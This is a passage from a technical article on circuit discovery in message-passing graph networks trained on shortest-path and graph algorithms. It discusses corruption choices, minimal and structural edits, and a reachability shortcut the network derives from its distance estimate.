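| Full network | 0.0578 |
| Circuit alone | 0.0545 |
| Network without the circuit | 21,870.7 |

The error is the sum of the relative errors at all nodes within two steps of the source, averaged over graphs. The circuit alone does slightly better than the full network, and the rest of the network is useless without it, so the circuit is both sufficient and necessary. Four more training runs produced circuits that used different neurons but did the same thing.

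He and colleagues also followed the circuit through training. The network performed well on large graphs after about 1,000 epochs, when a sufficient circuit needed 73 connections. That number fell to 31 after 2,000 epochs and 10 by 3,000. Comparisons between kinds of graph pairs should use the same saved version of the network, because a difference in circuit size could otherwise come from the stage of training.

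An earlier version of the experiment left out self-loops, so each node's old estimate wasn't among the messages it aggregated. That network needed 17 connections. Part of the extra circuitry computes the smaller of the best neighbour's value x and the node's own value y as x − max(x − y, 0). An edit that makes a node keep its old estimate instead of taking a neighbour's should change the output of this part, but an edit that only changes which neighbour has the best value shouldn't.

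### Aligned but not minimal

The corruption in this test keeps the two graphs aligned but sets every edge weight to 0 and swaps the starting values of the source (0) and all other nodes (B = 1,000). This makes eight changes in the four-node graph. After one step, the exact algorithm then estimates a distance of 0 for every node, while the clean distances are 0, 2, 3 and 4.

Such a pair can't separate the components that carry edge weights from those that carry the location of the source. In a ten-connection circuit, an experimenter can tell them apart by reading the circuit's own weights. In a larger circuit, the experimenter could use two pairs with smaller edits. One raises the weight of a–t from 2 to 5 and keeps the source at s. The other keeps the edge weights and moves the source from s to a, which shortens the distance to t from 4 to 2. A component that scores highly on only one of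 these pairs may carry only the kind of information changed in that pair.

With the broad corruption, integrated gradients are also computed partly on a problem that never occurs. Halfway between the clean and corrupted inputs, every node has the starting value 500, so the graph has no source. The method still found the correct circuit, but when two graphs differ only in the weight of a–t, every intermediate input is an ordinary shortest-path problem.

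The choice of corruption can also affect the circuit found in a language model. In an example from *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a model has to complete a range of years with a later year. The circuit found for this task can change substantially depending on whether the contrasting prompt uses a year ending in 01 or 00.

### Seven algorithms in one network

In their second study, He and colleagues trained one network on seven tasks. Each task has its own input and output layers, but all seven share a two-layer graph network that uses maximum aggregation and runs repeatedly. The shared part has 99,712 connections. The corrupted graphs keep their edges but lose all input features.

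| Task | Features removed | Right answer afterwards | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | Source, positions | Undefined | 98.3% |
| Depth-first search | Source, positions | Undefined | 36.4% |
| Dijkstra (shortest paths) | Source, positions, weights | Undefined | 81.5% |
| Prim (minimum spanning tree) | Source, positions, weights | Undefined | 48.2% |
| Bellman-Ford | Source, positions, weights | Undefined | 82.6% |
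| Articulation points | Positions | Unchanged | 97.4% |
| Bridges | Positions | Unchanged | 88.2% |

The test graphs had 80 nodes, but the study used 16-node graphs for circuit discovery. Accuracy on these smaller graphs was higher for most tasks but still only 71% for depth-first search, so many of the clean runs must contain wrong answers. This doesn't invalidate the circuits, because the study measured how well they reproduce the network's predictions, right or wrong. To find out how the network runs the algorithm correctly, one would restrict the pairs to target nodes it predicts correctly on both graphs.

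For most tasks, gradient-based scores found better circuits than ranking connections by weight. The gradient of the loss with respect to each weight often did better than attribution patching, even though it is a simpler score.

With K = 500, each circuit contained under 1% of the connections. The circuits for Dijkstra, Prim and Bellman-Ford overlapped considerably, and so did those for depth-first search, articulation points and bridges. He et al. conclude that the network reuses components for related tasks. This is plausible because the standard algorithms for articulation points and bridges both rely on depth-first search.

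The corruptions could also explain the first group. All three tasks lose the same three features, so any component that merely passes on edge weights could appear in all three circuits. The pairs from the section on thresholds would test this. Lowering the weight of b–t from 4 to 2 changes the right answer for Prim but not for Dijkstra or Bellman-Ford. If a shared component only carries weights, its value should change on all three tasks, but patching it should affect the output only for Prim. Identical corruption is a weaker explanation for the second group, because depth-first search loses the source as well as the positions.

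The corruption doesn't change which edges are bridges or which nodes are articulation points, so a network that followed the algorithm perfectly would give the same output on both graphs. The scoring loss also includes a term for differences between the hidden vectors, weighted by 0.1, so connections could receive nonzero scores even if no output changed.

The network may still need the position numbers as identifiers, since ordinary message passing can't tell the two graphs in the bridge pair apart without them. In that case, the circuits would show how the network uses the numbers, which is worth studying but is a different question from how it detects a bridge.

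### Structural edits

He and colleagues suggest changing the edges for these two tasks. A suitable clean graph has two squares, 1–2–3–4 and 5–6–7–8, joined by a bridge, the edge 4–5.

| Added edge | Is 4–5 still a bridge? | Articulation points |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 4 and 5 |
| 3–6 | No | None |
| 1–3 | Yes | 4 and 5 |

Adding edge 3–6 changes the answer for both tasks. Adding edge 1–3 is a control because it also joins two nodes of degree 2 but leaves both answers unchanged. The nodes keep their positions in every version.

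The added edge complicates the scoring because messages along 3–6 have no counterpart in the clean run, so the experimenter has to leave them unpatched. Integrated gradients also need intermediate graphs in which the edge is only partly present. Multiplying its messages by a number between 0 and 1 can fail under minimum aggregation, because a message of 0 can be the minimum and replace the true value. In a shortest-path network, giving the edge a very large weight comes much closer to deleting it and keeps the two graphs aligned. The gradient with respect to the network's weights needs no matching messages because it compares only the outputs of the two runs, but on the Bellman-Ford network it needed 12 connections, compared with 10 for attribution patching.

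No published study appears to have used structural edits to find circuits in a message-passing network trained on algorithms. The nearest later work, *Discovering Mechanisms in Tokenized Graph Transformers* (Shin, Jeong and Han, 2026), applied activation patching to a transformer that reads a graph as a sequence of node and edge tokens. It studied node degree, ring membership and shortest-path distance, and reports that the model identifies ring membership by gathering evidence that a node is outside a ring instead of detecting cycles. In a model of this type, moving one end of an edge changes a single token and keeps the sequence the same length, which makes alignment easier than in a message-passing network. The results therefore don't show how well structural edits would work in message-passing networks.

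### Does reachability come from distance?

Minimal pairs could also test another finding from MINAR. MINAR trained a version of the two-layer network to predict both each node's distance from the source and whether the source can reach it within two steps. The reachability task has its own input, a flag that marks the source. The circuit contained 11 of the 18,432 connections and reached 98.3% accuracy on reachability, compared with 100% for the full network. Without the circuit, accuracy fell to 82.0%, the same as predicting that every node is reachable.

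Reading the weights showed that the network doesn't run a separate search. It computes the reachability score from h, its internal value for the distance:

score = 2.6463 − 0.2927 · h

A positive score means "reachable", so the answer changes when h passes about 9.04. The shortcut didn't show up in the test accuracy, presumably because unreachable nodes keep a value near 1,000, far above any real distance in the test graphs.

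A real search would ignore edge weights, so the test is to raise one weight and check whether the reachability score changes. In the original four-node graph, t is always two steps from s. The table gives the predictions if h equals the distance.

| Edit | t's distance | Score from a real search | Score from the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | Baseline | 1.48 |
| b–t from 3 to 6 | 4 | No change | 1.48 |
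| a–t from 2 to 5 | 6 | No change | 0.89 |
| a–t and b–t both to 10 | 12 | No change | −0.87 |

The second and third rows add the same total weight, but only the third changes the distance. If the score falls in the third row but not the second, it depends on distance and not on weight in general. The change in the last row should make the network classify a reachable node as unreachable. In the trained network, h may have a different scale, so the experimenter would first need to measure it on ordinary graphs and adjust the weights to match.

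Patching can then trace how the weight change affects the output. Raising the weight of edge s–a to 5 also increases t's distance to 6 and changes a's vector after the first layer. If the shortcut is real, restoring that vector should return both the distance and the reachability score to their original values.

A complementary pair changes the flag and keeps the distance inputs fixed. In the path s–a–t–c–d–x, moving the flag from s to x puts it three steps from t, so a network that actually searches would now classify t as unreachable, while one that uses the shortcut would give the same score as before. The flag and the distance inputs now contradict each other, which never happens in training. An unchanged score would therefore be evidence for the shortcut, but a changed score could be the network's response to the contradiction.
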